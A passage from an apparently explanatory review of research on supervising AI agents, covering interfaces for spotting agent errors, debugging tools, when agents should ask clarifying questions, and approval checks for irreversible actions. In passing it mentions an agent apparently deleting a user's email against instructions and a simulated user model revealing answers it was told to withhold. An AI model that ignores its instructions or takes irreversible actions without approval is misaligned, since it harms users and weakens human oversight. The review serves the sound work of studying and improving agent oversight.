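Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three summaries of finished tasks with another 12 people. Participants liked a flowchart of the agent's process least and found the fewest errors with it. A "specification", which compared the result with what the user had asked for, worked best. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and the flowchart seems to have encouraged this reasoning.

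The researchers used their earlier findings to design a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A final group of 12 participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The extra speed could help someone supervising a live agent, but the added confidence could make them stop looking too soon. The tasks in this comparison had already finished, so participants could not interrupt the agent.

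Finding the mistake takes most of the time. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers whose agents work in teams. It shows every message the agents exchange and lets the developer pause the agents, return to an earlier message, edit it and continue from there. The two test runs contained 71 and 90 messages, or about 6,400 and 7,200 words. The shorter run takes about 25 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

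Six people had 15 minutes to diagnose each run, and they typically read for about ten minutes before editing anything. In a second study, eight people had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, and only two succeeded, even though all eight had received a list of the known errors in advance. Participants still rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, because it let them test their ideas about what had gone wrong. They were experienced with language models, and some had built agents, so an office worker like Alice would probably find these tasks harder.

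Going back to an earlier point doesn't undo everything an agent has done. AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every message, but it can't restore everything outside the agents. For example, it can return a browser to an earlier web page but can't undo what the agent did on that site. Likewise, if Alice's agent had sent an email, going back would not unsend it.

In early 2026 Anthropic changed the display of Claude Code, its coding agent, to show a count of files instead of their names. The company said this reduced noise, but developers complained that the names had told them when to interrupt. A developer who asked for a change to the login page might interrupt on seeing the agent open a billing file, but "Read 3 files" wouldn't show which files it had opened.

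Both positions are plausible. The AGDebugger study shows how much time people can spend reading a full log, and the details the developers described make it possible to interrupt an agent early. But the company's reason for the change and its customers' complaints don't measure its effect. A fair test would give people each display, have the agent start on some wrong files, and record how soon people stopped the agent. Until then, a reasonable compromise is to show the number of routine files and name any files outside the area the user asked about. The other names could be one click away, although people may not click, as with other forms of progressive disclosure.

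*AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for watching and steering agents during long tasks. Its comprehension study measured how quickly and accurately eight people could look up what agents had done, using either the new interface or an existing dashboard. This tests whether people can find an answer in a log when they know what to look for, but someone supervising a live agent also has to notice when something needs checking.

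### When should the agent stop and ask?

A live log helps only people who are watching it, and many don't want to. Participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, and one said that watching it constantly "defeats the whole purpose". They can do this if the agent asks for input at the right moments.

But asking a question interrupts the person, causes a delay while the agent waits, and reduces trust if the agent asks too often (*LHAW*, 2026). An ideal agent would ask only when the answer's value is likely to outweigh these drawbacks.

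The value of an answer falls as the agent works. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

*V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))*

*V(t)* is the value of the missing information at time *t*, and *C(t)* is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Alice's agent has misunderstood which mail counts as old, and fixing the mistake would take her 30 minutes. Asking her at the start saves her six minutes on average (0.2 × 30), so it is worthwhile if the interruption takes two minutes of her time. Once three-quarters of the agent's actions depend on its guess, her answer can save at most 1.5 minutes, so the same interruption is no longer worthwhile.

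To measure the decline, Gulati and colleagues removed a detail from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it later, in a message worded like an afterthought from the user. The table covers one of their three sets of tasks, in which agents use various software tools. It shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. "Goal" means what the user wanted the agent to produce, and "input" means the data it should use.

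| When the agent got the missing detail | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent needs to know the goal almost immediately. An agent that learned it 10% of the way through a task did nearly as well as one that knew it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone when the agent learned it at 30%. Gulati and colleagues say that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway, but this overstates it, since providing that information at 30% raised success only from 33% to 36%.

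A late clarification can be useful when the agent can still check its work against it. In one set of programming tasks, an agent told about a missing rule or limit when it was 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% if it never found out. This result is an exception to the same study's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

When the agents were free to ask questions, they did not follow this pattern. In 300 such sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better. The experiments also used scripted answers, so they measure how much the information helps the agent, but not how much the interruption disrupts a person.

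A few well-placed requests for help could make an agent much more accurate. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 difficult questions, with a language model playing the user. The system answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question, although the system asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none. Its notes often contained the solution, which the researchers had instructed it not to reveal. A real user may know less and take longer to reply.

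Developers' stated preferences are consistent with having an agent stop at a few fixed points. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% wanted a coding agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. 57% also said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, while two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. More than half of the 21 worried about losing their understanding of the code. A milestone check might help them keep it, even when the agent has made no mistake.

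These are reports of what people want, and people may not review a milestone carefully when it arrives. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the task, and continue as they verify its work, so no single stopping point covers all of their oversight.

Besides answering an agent's questions, a person may need to approve its actions, because an agent can be confident and still be about to do damage. Magentic-UI checks every action before the agent takes it. Its developers have labelled each type of action as never, possibly or always irreversible. The agent can scroll a page without approval, but it always needs the user's approval to upload a file. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a separate language model determines whether approval is needed.

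People in the study wanted the agent to ask for approval of payments, emails and subscriptions. Six of the 12 thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which they could easily reverse. Others preferred too many requests to too few. Some were irritated at having to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Several wanted to be able to tell the agent what to do instead, rather than only approve or refuse.

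A check of this kind might have protected Summer Yue's inbox, because Magentic-UI's software applies it whether or not the agent follows its instructions. However, the protection depends on how actions are labelled. If deleting a message is labelled as a button click, the second model has to recognise the danger. When it does, the agent waits, which delays a user who is away from her computer but keeps her messages from being deleted.
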